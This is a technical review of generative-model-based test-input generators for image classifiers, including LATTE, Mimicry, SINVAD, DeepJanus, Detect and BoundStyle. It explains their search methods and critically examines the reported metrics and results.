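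A failure here means only that the classifier's prediction changed. Nobody checked whether people still saw the seed's class in the new image, and Duan and colleagues say that these changes are not definite errors. Instead, they measured the cosine distance between the seed and the new image in the features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. LATTE's average distance was 0.112 on MNIST, 0.103 on CIFAR-10 and 0.066 on ImageNet, compared with 0.159, 0.142 and 0.114 for Mimicry. LATTE's images were closer to their seeds by this measure, but that does not guarantee that they kept the same class.

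Some failures may also come from the autoencoder. LATTE compares the prediction for the decoded image with the prediction for the original, and a VQ-VAE never reconstructs an image perfectly. Duan and colleagues tried moves of one to five segments but report no result for zero segments, which would show how often reconstruction alone changes the prediction.

Longer moves produced more failures, but the increase slowed after three or four segments while the images kept drifting away from their seeds. On MNIST with LeNet-5, the DINOv2 distance from the seed reached about 0.29 at five segments. Beyond five, the images increasingly resembled the anchor, so Duan and colleagues set five as the maximum. They made three the default because it best balanced the number of failures against this distance. In describing this experiment, they report more than 4,300 failures for LeNet-5 at three segments,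 but the main table lists 2,875 for the same setting.

In a second experiment, LATTE searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. The comparison included CIT4DNN, a tool that systematically combines different ranges of an autoencoder's latent values. Each tool generated 10,000 images per dataset.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
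| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

When two classifiers disagree about an image with one correct label, at least one of them is wrong, so the tester can detect an error without knowing the label. This reasoning fails for an image halfway between two classes, because both answers may be defensible. LATTE moves seeds towards other classes, which probably produces more such images than ordinary sampling would, and its counts do not separate them from real errors.

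The same fixed step, with a different random target each time, would be easy to take in StyleGAN's W space, but Duan and colleagues did not try it. Their comparison with Mimicry changes both the generator and the search, so it is unclear how much of LATTE's lead comes from using many targets and how much from the VQ-VAE.

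## Optimising the mixture: how Mimicry searches for boundary images

With a separate mixing weight for each layer, a small StyleGAN has eight weights, which rules out binary search. Trying every combination of only eleven values per layer (0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1) would mean generating about 214 million mixtures for one source and one target, which would take StyleGAN2 about twelve days at 5 milliseconds each. The version of Mimicry that Weißl and colleagues published in October 2025 therefore uses an evolutionary algorithm, with a budget of 15,000 classifier queries for each boundary image.

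### One run from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants an image at the edge of the class "3", using a generator with eight layers. The run goes as follows.

1. The program draws a latent vector for a 3, renders the image and passes it to the classifier. If the classifier doesn't answer "3", the program draws again.
2. It looks up the class that the classifier ranks second, say "5", and draws a target vector of that class.
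3. It creates a population of candidates. Each candidate is a list of eight random mixing weights, one per layer.
4. For each candidate, it mixes the source and target vectors layer by layer, renders the result and records the classifier's confidences.
5. It gives each candidate two scores, one for how evenly the confidences are balanced and one for how unusual the weights are.
6. It keeps the better candidates, combines and slightly alters their weights to make new ones, and returns to step 4.

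The algorithm evolves only the weights, not pixels or the individual numbers inside a latent vector, so every image is a blend of one 3 and one 5. With a population of 100, for example, the budget would last 150 generations.

### Balance and novelty

The balance score compares two confidences:

imbalance = |y₁ − y₂| / (y₁ + y₂)

Here y₁ is the confidence in the source class and y₂ the confidence in its strongest rival. If the classifier returns 0.90 for "3" and 0.08 for "5", the difference is 0.82 and the sum 0.98, so the imbalance is 0.84. At 0.48 and 0.46, it is 0.02. An exact tie gives 0, so lower is better. (The paper's prose says that balance makes the value higher, which contradicts the formula.)

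Weißl and colleagues call this measure "dynamic" confidence balance because the target class can change during a run. For example, some mixtures of a 3 and a 5 may close a loop, making "8" the classifier's second choice. The program then scores the balance between "3" and "8". If it kept comparing "3" with "5", it would give a poor score to an image that had almost reached the boundary between "3" and "8".

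The formula leaves out the other classes. A digit with 0.20 for "3", 0.20 for "8" and the remaining 0.60 spread over the other eight classes gets a perfect score of 0, even though the classifier's prediction is highly uncertain. Neither score rewards similarity to the seed.

The novelty score measures how far a candidate's weights are from those in an archive of earlier solutions. Without such a score, an evolutionary search can keep finding similar solutions. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) report that early trials of their tool DeepJanus got stuck in a tiny part of the boundary until they added a reward for novelty.

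DeepJanus compares the pixels of the images, whereas Mimicry compares only the weights, and different weights can produce nearly the same image. For example, the finest layer of a small StyleGAN mostly controls colour, so changing its weight from 0 to 1 on greyscale digits may give a high novelty score while leaving the digit almost the same.

### Choosing survivors with AGE-MOEA-II

A candidate can do well on one score and badly on the other. Mimicry chooses among candidates using AGE-MOEA-II, an algorithm from *An Improved Pareto Front Modeling Algorithm for Large-scale Many-Objective Optimization* (Panichella, 2022). The algorithm doesn't add the scores together, so nobody has to decide how to weight balance against novelty. The table gives four invented candidates.

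| Candidate | Confidence in "3" | Confidence in "5" | Imbalance (lower is better) | Distance from archived weights (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. C dominates D because its imbalance is lower and its weights are more unusual. Among A, B and C, each gain on one score comes with a loss on the other, so none dominates another and all three form the first front. D goes into the second front, which contains the candidates that only members of the first front dominate.

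In each generation, the algorithm pools the old candidates with the new ones, sorts them into fronts and fills the places in the next generation one front at a time. Eventually it reaches a front with more members than there are places left, as it would if only two places were left for A, B and C. It then ranks that front's members by a survival score, which combines closeness to the ideal (the best value on every score) with distance from the other members. A candidate in a crowded part of the front is more likely to drop out.

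To measure these distances, AGE-MOEA-II first estimates how the front curves. It rescales the scores so that the ideal is at 0 on each, then looks for the exponent p in this equation, where a₁ and a₂ are the rescaled scores of a candidate on the front:

a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ = 1

The front is straight when p = 1 and a quarter circle when p = 2. When p is below 1, the front bends in towards the ideal point. A candidate at (0.6, 0.8) gives p = 2, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The algorithm finds p with the Newton–Raphson method, which repeatedly improves a guess. Starting from p = 1, it reaches about 1.97 after one step and 2.00 after two. The algorithm then measures the distance between candidates along the curve rather than in a straight line.

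Panichella tested AGE-MOEA-II on 17 benchmark problems with three, six and nine objectives, and it outperformed its predecessor and four other algorithms. Mimicry has only two objectives, so the front is a simple curve, and an older algorithm might well be just as effective.

In boundary testing, keeping the whole front also wastes some of the 15,000 queries on mixtures that are nowhere near the boundary. Candidate A, for example, belongs to the first front because of its unusual weights, although the classifier is still 90 percent confident that it shows a 3.

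### How the two baselines search

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus, neither of which uses a GAN.

SINVAD starts from a real image and encodes it as a latent vector with a variational autoencoder. For MNIST, Kang and colleagues used vectors of 400 numbers. SINVAD adds random noise to copies of the vector to form a population, decodes each new vector into an image and queries the classifier. It minimises a fitness value, which is infinite if the label hasn't changed and otherwise equals the distance between the new vector and the original. To make the next generation, SINVAD joins parts of two good vectors, adds a little noise and resets some of the numbers to their original values. The search therefore moves back towards the original vector as long as the label stays changed, and tends to end just beyond the boundary.

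To check that SINVAD's images mean something to people, Kang and colleagues had 300 people rate, from 1 to 5, how much images of digits and letters resembled the source class and the target class. They defined a confusion score as 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. SINVAD's images scored higher than those from two pixel-level attacks, which Kang and colleagues took as evidence that SINVAD searches among realistic images. But an image gets the top score of 5 whenever its two ratings are equal, even if both are 1. The score therefore can't distinguish a digit that could be a 7 or a 9 from a meaningless smudge, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure validity directly.

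DeepJanus works with pairs of images. It makes two copies of the vector drawing of a correctly classified digit and moves a randomly chosen point in one of them. For each image, it computes the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other class, then multiplies the two differences. A smaller product is better. For example, differences of 0.42 and 0.10 give a product of 0.042. If the second difference falls to −0.02, the classifier has mislabelled that image and the product is negative. DeepJanus then records a fixed score of −1, the best possible.

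A second objective rewards pairs that contain two similar images and differ from the pairs in the archive. The search returns near-identical images, one classified correctly and the other not. Because the score is fixed, a confident mistake counts as much as a narrow one. DeepJanus therefore does not optimise for equal confidences, and SINVAD approaches them only indirectly.

### The experiment and the boundary distance

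The comparison used MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ten classes from ImageNet. For each dataset, the classifier under test was a WideResNet-50-2, a convolutional network with 50 layers and more channels per layer than the standard design. Each tool had to produce ten boundary images per class, with up to 15,000 queries per image, or 1.5 million per dataset. DeepJanus can't generate photographs, so it ran only on the first three datasets.

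The main measure was boundary distance, the Euclidean distance between the classifier's actual confidences and those at the ideal boundary, where two classes get 0.5 each and the rest get 0. For an image with 0.48 for "3", 0.46 for "5" and the rest spread evenly, it is about 0.05. For confidences of 0.90 and 0.08, it is 0.58. The muddled digit, with 0.20 for each of two classes, has a distance of 0.47, so this measure detects a problem that the imbalance score misses.

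Mimicry came closer to the boundary than the baselines, by a factor of up to 25 according to the journal abstract. The difference was statistically significant in seven of eight comparisons, all except MNIST against SINVAD (p = 0.28). The evidence from that comparison, which involves the simplest dataset and the closest competitor, doesn't support the abstract's unqualified claim that Mimicry outperforms the baselines with statistical significance.

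Mimicry is also the only one of the three tools that directly optimises something close to boundary distance. A DeepJanus pair can meet the tool's design goal and still score poorly on boundary distance if the misclassified image has a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong class. The result is therefore good evidence that Mimicry finds near-ties, but weaker evidence that it is a better testing tool.

### Escaped searches, covered classes and running time

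A search can also end at the wrong boundary. The escape ratio is the share of images for which the seed's class is no longer among the classifier's top two. If a search starts from a white shark and the classifier ranks the final image "electric ray" first and "hammerhead" second, the image may lie on a boundary, but not on one of the white shark class that the tester wanted to examine. The table shows the escape ratios and the average running times per image, scaled to 15,000 iterations.

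| Dataset | Escape ratio, Mimicry | Escape ratio, SINVAD | Escape ratio, DeepJanus | Time, Mimicry | Time, SINVAD | Time, DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 79 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 77 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 78 s | 4 s | 105 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | n/a | 81 s | 5 s | n/a |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | n/a | 413 s | 8 s | n/a |

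On ImageNet, 59 percent of SINVAD's images escaped, compared with 7 percent of Mimicry's. A difference was to be expected, because Mimicry's balance score includes the source class throughout, while SINVAD only requires the label to change.

Image quality probably matters too. SINVAD tended to blur complex images, and a blurred shark can stop looking like a shark without resembling any other particular class.

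SINVAD also stopped early on the harder datasets. It makes smaller changes when the search isn't succeeding, and eventually stops. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped at the smallest budget it could use, so the tools did different amounts of searching even though their budgets were equal. Kang and colleagues' 2024 experiments did not include CIFAR-10, and their ImageNet pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. SINVAD might do better if it were tuned for CIFAR-10 and larger ImageNet pictures.

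It would certainly remain much faster. Mimicry takes a little over two hours to generate a hundred images on the small datasets and about eleven and a half hours on ImageNet. DeepJanus is fast on digits, but its time on SVHN varied widely, averaging 105 seconds with a standard deviation of 258, because its changes depend on finding certain patterns in the vector drawing that cluttered house numbers often lack.

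Label coverage measures how evenly the boundary images spread over the possible rival classes, from 0 if every image has the same rival to 1 if the spread is perfectly even. Weißl and colleagues conclude that Mimicry significantly outperforms the baselines on this measure too, but their tests support this in only three of eight comparisons: against DeepJanus on SVHN, and against SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tests were one-tailed, with p-values near 0 favouring Mimicry and those near 1 favouring the baseline. On MNIST the p-values were 0.986 against SINVAD and 0.998 against DeepJanus, so both baselines covered the classes more evenly than Mimicry.

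That may not be a fault. A 7 looks like only a few other digits, and noise can score well on coverage by pushing images into classes at random. Covering all classes evenly is the wrong goal when only a few pairs of classes have a meaningful boundary. Weißl and colleagues argue on their project page that aiming at chosen classes is most valuable in such cases.

### Why Laplacian variance favours DeepJanus

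The study also tried to measure whether a tool changes an image's structure or merely blurs it. The program subtracts the boundary image from the original and applies a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel of the difference with its neighbours. The filter returns values near 0 where brightness changes smoothly, and large positive and negative values at sharp edges. Their variance is therefore low for blurring and high for new strokes or outlines.

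By this measure, DeepJanus scored higher than Mimicry on all three datasets it could handle. But DeepJanus redraws every digit from curves, which leaves pixels either black or white, while StyleGAN and autoencoders also produce greys. The hard edges raise the variance no matter how little the shape has changed. Random static would score highly for the same reason. The measure is more useful for comparing Mimicry with SINVAD, since both produce smooth greys. Mimicry scored significantly higher than SINVAD on every dataset except FashionMNIST.

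### How the novelty score turns mixing into swapping

Mimicry can give each layer any weight between 0 and 1, but most of the weights it selected were close to 0 or 1. It therefore often took a layer almost entirely from the source or the target, as in plain swapping.

The novelty score rewards distance from earlier weights, which pushes the search toward the corners of the weight space. With two layers, the possible pairs of weights fill a square, and the points farthest apart are opposite corners. With eight layers, the weights fill an eight-dimensional cube with 256 corners, one for each possible swap. Two random points inside this cube are typically about 1.1 apart, while two random corners are about 2 apart.

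Weißl and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing the novelty score. The weights then spread more evenly between 0 and 1, and some layers showed distinct preferences. When the novelty score is used, an extreme weight may therefore reflect the search's reward for novelty rather than the classifier's sensitivity to that layer. Extreme weights can also damage the picture, just as plain swapping can.

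They also summarised the use of the weights in one number per dataset, as a rough indicator of how complex the manipulation was. It was 0.70 for MNIST, 0.72 for FashionMNIST, 0.76 for SVHN, 0.68 for CIFAR-10 and 0.74 for ImageNet. They see it as increasing with the complexity of the data, except for CIFAR-10. But ImageNet also falls below SVHN, so the evidence for this increase comes from the three simplest datasets.

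### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The first version of Mimicry, by Abdellatif and colleagues, was a different kind of search.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Swaps whole layers, in eight fixed combinations | Chooses a separate weight for each layer |
| Search | Up to 100 attempts per seed | Evolutionary search with up to 15,000 queries |
| Aim | A changed label | Nearly equal confidences and novel weights |
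| Similarity to the seed | Checked with SSIM and L2 limits | Not among the two scores |
| Datasets | MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | The same four and ten ImageNet classes |
| Classifiers | Different networks, including a vision transformer | WideResNet-50-2 throughout |
| Baselines | DeepJanus | DeepJanus and SINVAD |

The similarity limits greatly affected Mimicry's results in 2024. For seeds with a confidence below 1, Mimicry changed the label within the limits for 85 of 100 on MNIST, 80 on FashionMNIST, 85 on SVHN and 70 on CIFAR-10. For seeds with a confidence of exactly 1, it did so for 24, 3, 1 and 0 of 100, respectively. Mimicry changed the label for all 100 of the fully confident CIFAR-10 seeds, but all the altered images were outside the limits.

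This also affects the 2024 comparison with DeepJanus, in which Mimicry found 176 boundary images on FashionMNIST and DeepJanus found 88. Only 83 of the 176 met Mimicry's own similarity limits. The 2025 version drops these limits from its scores, so it can reach a boundary from almost any seed, but this removes a safeguard against images that no longer look like the seed. People recognised the source class in fewer than half of this version's images on every dataset.

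The binary search that Merabishvili and colleagues used in 2026, with the limits restored, takes about ten queries per target instead of thousands. Their study did not use the evolutionary search in any setting, so it is unclear how much its extra queries improve the images.

### Comparisons still to be made

The 2025 study doesn't separate the contributions of Mimicry's parts. SINVAD and DeepJanus differ from Mimicry in both the generator and the search, so StyleGAN might account for most of the advantage. A simple control would draw 15,000 random sets of layer weights, render them with the same StyleGAN and keep the best-balanced image. If that image came nearly as close to the boundary as Mimicry's, a tester could do without the evolutionary algorithm.

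DeepJanus may also have been at a disadvantage. In their original digit experiments, Riccio and Tonella ran it for 4,000 generations with a population of 100, to map as much of the boundary as possible in one search. With the same population, 15,000 queries allow at most 150 generations.

The choice of classifiers also limits how far the results generalise. All five share one architecture, so a vision transformer might respond differently to the same mixtures. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 0.81, while the vision transformer in the 2024 study reached 0.97, and a more accurate classifier may have boundaries that are harder to reach. Results on ten ImageNet classes are also weak evidence about a classifier that has to distinguish a thousand, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

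The study also did not examine whether Mimicry's images can be used to tell a good classifier from a bad one. Riccio and Tonella tested this for DeepJanus with two digit classifiers of the same design. One had an accuracy of 99.11 percent, and the other had an accuracy of 84.34 percent because it was trained with a much lower learning rate. They measured the average pixel distance between the boundary images and a plain digit from a handwriting-style font. The better classifier's boundary was farther from the plain digit, and its boundary images were harder for people to recognise. Boundary distance as Mimicry's evaluation defines it can't be used for this comparison, because a good classifier and a bad one can both have images on which two classes tie.

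## Changing one visual feature at a time

When mixing a red car with a white lorry changes the classifier's answer, the tester can't tell whether the colour or the outline caused the change. *Explaining in Style* (2021) raises the same objection to tools that explain a classifier by morphing one class into another.

To test whether colour caused a change in a classifier's output, a tester has to change the colour without changing the outline. StyleGAN's style values in S, one per channel, come closest to allowing this. Chen and colleagues' tool, Detect, changes these values one at a time and sorts the results by whether the change should have affected the classifier's output. For example, a glasses classifier that responds to raised eyebrows has probably learned a shortcut.

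### How Detect works

Detect goes through these steps for each seed:

1. It generates an image, passes it to the classifier under test and records the logit.
2. It ranks the channels by how strongly each one affects the logit.
3. It pushes the top-ranked channels one at a time, in the direction that should lower the logit, and keeps those that cause a large drop. Chen and colleagues call these channels influential.
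4. It asks a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures, whether the change affects the task.
5. If the change is irrelevant to the task, Detect calls the feature spurious and keeps the seed's label. If it is relevant, Detect adjusts the push until the image lies just across the decision boundary, then asks the vision-language model for a new label.

Suppose a glasses classifier returns a single logit, which is positive when it detects glasses. The seed shows a face with glasses and has a logit of 5.0. The table gives invented results for three channels. Sensitivity is the change in the logit per unit increase in the channel.

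| Channel | Sensitivity | Push | New logit | Drop | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −10 | −1.5 | 6.5 | The glasses disappear |
| B | −0.25 | +10 | 2.2 | 2.8 | The eyebrows rise |
| C | 0.10 | −10 | 4.1 | 0.9 | The light dims |

In their study of irrelevant features, Chen and colleagues counted a channel as influential if the logit fell by more than 40 percent. Here that means a fall of more than 2.0, which channels A and B both produce. For B, the classifier still predicts "glasses", and its confidence only falls from 0.99 to 0.90, but Detect records a robustness failure because the eyebrows should not affect the logit this much. Detect can therefore record a failure even when the classifier's prediction is correct. The percentage rule also makes it easy to find influential channels for seeds the classifier is uncertain about, since a logit of 0.5 only has to fall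 by more than 0.2.

Detect gives the vision-language model the original image, the altered image and a mask of the differences, and prompts it to judge only whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. It repeats this for several faces and takes a majority vote for each channel. In the example, A is relevant and B is spurious.

Detect then uses hill climbing, which tries small adjustments and keeps those that help, to find the smallest push on A that still changes the answer. A push of −8 might give a logit of −0.05. The image may now show faint, half-vanished frames, so the seed's label no longer applies, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Chen and colleagues show two faces on which they pushed a glasses feature. The glasses disappeared from one face, and the classifier correctly stopped detecting them. They remained on the other, but the classifier missed them.

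Some channels remove the glasses and also shift the eyebrows slightly. Detect treats these channels as relevant and ignores the side effect. This rule favours the classifier, because a response to the eyebrows then counts as a response to the glasses.

### Ranking the channels

The face generator has 9,088 style channels, too many to adjust one by one for every seed. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of ranking them.

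The gradient method calculates the sensitivity of every channel in one backward pass through the classifier and the synthesis network. SmoothGrad does this ten times with random noise added to the style values and averages the results, so the estimate depends less on one exact image. Finite differences needs only the classifier's output. For each of the 9,088 channels, the program increases the channel by a small amount, generates the image, and divides the change in the logit by the size of the increase. The table shows averages over 50 faces.

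| Ranking method | Drop in the logit after pushing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 5.5 s |
| SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 5.8 s |
| Finite differences | 0.06 | 139.5 s |

Chen and colleagues chose SmoothGrad, although its lead over the plain gradient is small compared with the variation between results. Finite differences performed surprisingly poorly, since with a small enough increase the method should measure the same sensitivity as the gradient. The increase may have been badly chosen, or rounding errors may have hidden its effect. Finite differences would be worth tuning because it is the only one of the three methods that works without the classifier's weights.

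A tester could also save a third of the time by skipping the 3,040 channels that act on the conversion to colour. *StyleSpace Analysis* found that these change colours without altering shapes or facial features. But the tester could then miss a classifier's shortcut if it was based on colour.

Most channels with large effects were in the early layers, so Detect keeps the 15 highest-ranked channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top 5 in each of the finest layers.

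Detect pushes every channel by the same amount, 10, which Chen and colleagues chose to make a visible change without damaging the image. But *StyleSpace Analysis* warns that too strong a push makes the picture unrealistic and leads classifiers to give unexpected answers. *Generative Fields* (2025) describes a similar problem in a program that optimised style values, where a badly drawn face could score better than a good one. Its solution was a penalty that grows as a channel moves away from its usual range, measured in standard deviations. A push of 10 is two standard deviations for a channel with a standard deviation of 5, but ten for a channel with a standard deviation of 1. Setting the push in standard deviations would probably make Detect's comparisons between channels fairer.

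### Detect against Mimicry

Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry on four tasks, using 50 seeds for each: detecting glasses, classifying gender, recognising 78 dog breeds and detecting cars. They also ran a simplified version, Detect*, which skips the vision-language model and pushes every highly ranked channel until the classifier's answer changes. They used only Detect* for dogs and cars, because general-purpose vision-language models may not be able to identify the features that define a breed, and the car generator produces only cars, so no change should affect the classifier's answer.

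MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares two images at several sizes, with 1 for identical images.

| Task | Tool | Time | MS-SSIM (higher is more similar) | Boundary distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Detect | 1.3 s | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Glasses | Detect* | 1.3 s | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Glasses | Mimicry | 96.8 s | 0.42 | 3.00 |
| Gender | Detect | 1.3 s | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Gender | Detect* | 3.8 s | 0.71 | 0.57 |
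| Gender | Mimicry | 96.3 s | 0.42 | 1.87 |
| Cars | Detect* | 3.2 s | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Cars | Mimicry | 51.0 s | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Dogs | Detect* | 3.7 s | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Dogs | Mimicry | 12.3 s | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Detect's time of 1.3 seconds can't include a full ranking of the channels, which alone took 5.8 seconds. The reported time may exclude the ranking, or the ranking's time may be spread over several test images. With a full ranking for each test, Detect would take about 7 seconds on glasses, still far less than Mimicry's 97. On dogs, it would take about 9.5 seconds to Mimicry's 12.3, if the ranking took as long there as on faces.

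Detect's higher MS-SSIM scores are expected, because it makes a small change to one channel, while Mimicry mixes in a whole second image and has no score that rewards similarity to the seed. A tool that returned the seed unchanged would score a perfect 1. Similarity is still useful for a robustness test, because people are more likely to see the original class, but it is much less useful to a tester looking for new mixtures of two classes.

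Boundary distance is a fairer measure here. Detect* came closer to the boundary on both face tasks, and Mimicry came closer on cars. The difference on dogs could easily be chance. The large gap on glasses is partly due to the task, because Mimicry has no second class to use as a target, as in the HyNeA study.

Chen and colleagues think the car detector may respond only to coarser changes than a single channel can make. On gender, Detect* did better than Mimicry, but full Detect did worse. Perceived gender depends on many features at once, so changing just one of the channels that the vision-language model accepts as relevant may not be enough to reach the boundary.

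### Two accurate classifiers, different irrelevant features

Chen and colleagues then used Detect to compare two glasses classifiers on 88 generated faces. For the first, they took ResNet50, a convolutional network, and trained all its layers further on the CelebA face photographs. For the second, they chose SWAG, a vision transformer, for its reported robustness to irrelevant features. They kept its main network fixed and trained only two new layers on top. Their analysis covers channels that were influential for more than one input.

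| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real test photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| All influential channels | 236 | 450 |
| Channels influential for more than one input | 94 | 60 |
| Counted as relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Counted as irrelevant | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share | 65% | 41% |

Although both classifiers were over 99 percent accurate, 65 percent of ResNet50's influential channels were relevant to the task, compared with 41 percent of SWAG's. The irrelevant features that affected SWAG were face width, lighting and exposure, while those that affected ResNet50 were smaller details such as eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames. A test on real photographs would probably not have revealed any of this. For a car detector, the irrelevant features included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint.

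The percentages are less exact than they look. The relevant and irrelevant channels add up to 104 for ResNet50 and 95 for SWAG, although only 94 and 60 channels were selected. Some channels apparently count as both relevant and irrelevant, even though the majority vote should give each channel one label. Dividing by the number of selected channels gives relevant shares of 72 percent for ResNet50 and 65 percent for SWAG, which is a much smaller gap. Counting altered images instead of channels gives 79 and 33 percent. ResNet50 has the higher share in all three calculations, but the difference ranges from 7 to 46 percentage points.

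Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG's fixed main network prevented it from adapting to the task. That is plausible, but the two classifiers also differ in architecture and earlier training. One could test this explanation by training all of SWAG's layers on the face photographs and running Detect again.

The researchers also tried SpRAy, an older method that makes a heatmap of the pixels behind each prediction and groups similar heatmaps. Many of the heatmaps highlighted the area around the glasses. These heatmaps can't show whether the classifier is responding to the presence of glasses or to the style of the frames. Detect can change one without changing the other.

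### Features that don't move alone

This method suits faces well. *StyleSpace Analysis* looked for channels that consistently affect one part of the picture, such as the hair or a wheel. In the face generator, 31 percent of the channels that control features did this, compared with 15 percent for cars and 8 percent for bedrooms. Detect may therefore be less able to isolate features in other subjects.

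Even in faces, some features change together because they occurred together in the training photographs. *StyleSpace Analysis* found no channel that controlled bags under the eyes without also affecting eye size, or high cheekbones without also affecting smiling. The channel for earrings also affected gender. Combining channels doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a direction through StyleGAN3's S that was meant to change age also made faces more masculine as they got older. If a gender classifier changed its answer along that direction, a tester might wrongly conclude that it was responding to age.

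A generator may also be unable to draw the feature that matters. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of retinal photographs, in which a disease may show only in fine details. A generator trained without the classifier may leave these out, because they make little difference to how real the picture looks. StylEx, the tool the paper introduces, therefore trains a StyleGAN together with the classifier, penalising any difference between the classifier's output for a real image and its output for the generator's copy.

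StylEx then tries every style value in both directions on many images and selects the one with the largest average effect. It sets aside the images whose classification that value can explain and repeats the search on the rest. Detect's first round of pushes is similar, but it uses a generator trained independently of the classifier. This lets a tester compare ResNet50 and SWAG on the same features, whereas StylEx would give each classifier its own generator and set of features. However, Detect can miss a shortcut that depends on something its generator doesn't draw.

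Small changes in the logit need a control too. *StyleSpace Analysis* regenerated the same faces with different noise inputs, which altered only fine details in the hair, skin and background, and found that the classifiers' logits still changed slightly. A tester can regenerate each seed's image with different noise and ignore any effect no larger than the logit change this produces.

Checking whether a push has changed other features is harder. Using a separate classifier for each feature is unreliable because these classifiers pick up the same coincidences. For example, a lipstick classifier trained mostly on women may fail to recognise lipstick on a man. *StyleSpace Analysis* therefore relied on how much the classifier's logit changed instead of its yes-or-no answer. Asking people whether other features have changed is more dependable.

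### Following the gradient through many channels

Detect uses gradients to choose channels, while an older kind of search uses them to change all the style values at once. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) did this with the original StyleGAN. At each step, the search calculated how each style value affected the classifier's loss for a wrong class, usually the one with the lowest predicted probability. It then moved each value by 0.004 in the direction that reduced the loss, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake.

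On images of scenes, cars and cats generated by StyleGANs trained on the LSUN photograph collection, the search took 6.8 steps on average, or 9.1 when the tester chose the wrong class in advance. The same search on the noise inputs took 3.7 and 4.5 steps, respectively. By comparison, Mimicry allows up to 15,000 queries per image.

Poursaeed and colleagues asked three people to name the class of each altered LSUN image. The majority chose the original class for 98.7 percent of the style-based images and 99.7 percent of the noise-based ones. People took 70.8 percent of the style-based images for real photographs, compared with 74.7 percent of unaltered StyleGAN images. These very good results are probably due largely to the tiny steps and to stopping at the classifier's first mistake.

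The label check did not cover Poursaeed and colleagues' other task, classifying gender in faces. They observed that some women's faces became more masculine and that some men lost their beards, so some of the classifier's changed predictions may have been correct.

They also tested the images on a classifier with a certified defence, which guarantees the same answer for any sufficiently small change to the pixels. Its accuracy fell from 63.1 percent to 21.7 percent on style-based images. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a new colour scheme or camera angle changes the pixels by far more than it covers.

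When all the style values change, it is again unclear which visual feature affected the classifier's output. Poursaeed and colleagues could narrow the cause by changing only the first, middle or last six of the 18 layers, but each group still controls many features. The method has been more useful for training. Training on such images raised their LSUN classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 88.9 to 89.5 percent. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) also uses this search to train classifiers.

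*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest version, BoundStyle, to test and retrain face-recognition systems. BoundStyle starts from a real photograph and finds a StyleGAN3 latent vector that reproduces it. It then takes up to 30 gradient steps to make the system stop matching the face to another photograph of the same person. After each step, if the total change to the latent vector exceeds a limit, β, BoundStyle shortens it. This took about 8 seconds per image, compared with 79 for DiffPrivate, which uses a diffusion model. The 8 seconds exclude the time spent finding the vectors and adjusting the generator to the photographs, which works out at about 15 seconds for each pair of photographs in the training set.

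At the largest limit, the average share of pairs that seven systems matched correctly fell from about 99 percent to 46 percent on one dataset and 37 percent on another. But Shapira and colleagues also asked 181 people whether the edited pairs showed the same person:

| Limit on the change | Pairs people judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| No edit | About 85% |
| β = 1 | 64.8% |
| β = 1.5 | 57.3% |
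| β = 2 | 48.2% |
| β = 3 | 33.2% |

At β = 3, people recognised even fewer of the pairs than the systems did. At β = 1, human accuracy had already fallen by about a quarter, while the systems had lost about 6 percent of theirs on one dataset and 18 percent on the other. In many of the failures, the face may therefore have stopped looking like the same person. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest edits as stress tests rather than realistic cases.

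Principal component analysis can recover some information about causes after a search has changed everything at once. Applied to the changes BoundStyle made to many faces, it gave the directions in which those changes varied most. The main ones corresponded to ageing, lighting together with nose shape, a younger appearance, head pose and face width. These directions show what the search tended to change, but each would have to be tested separately to show what caused the failures.

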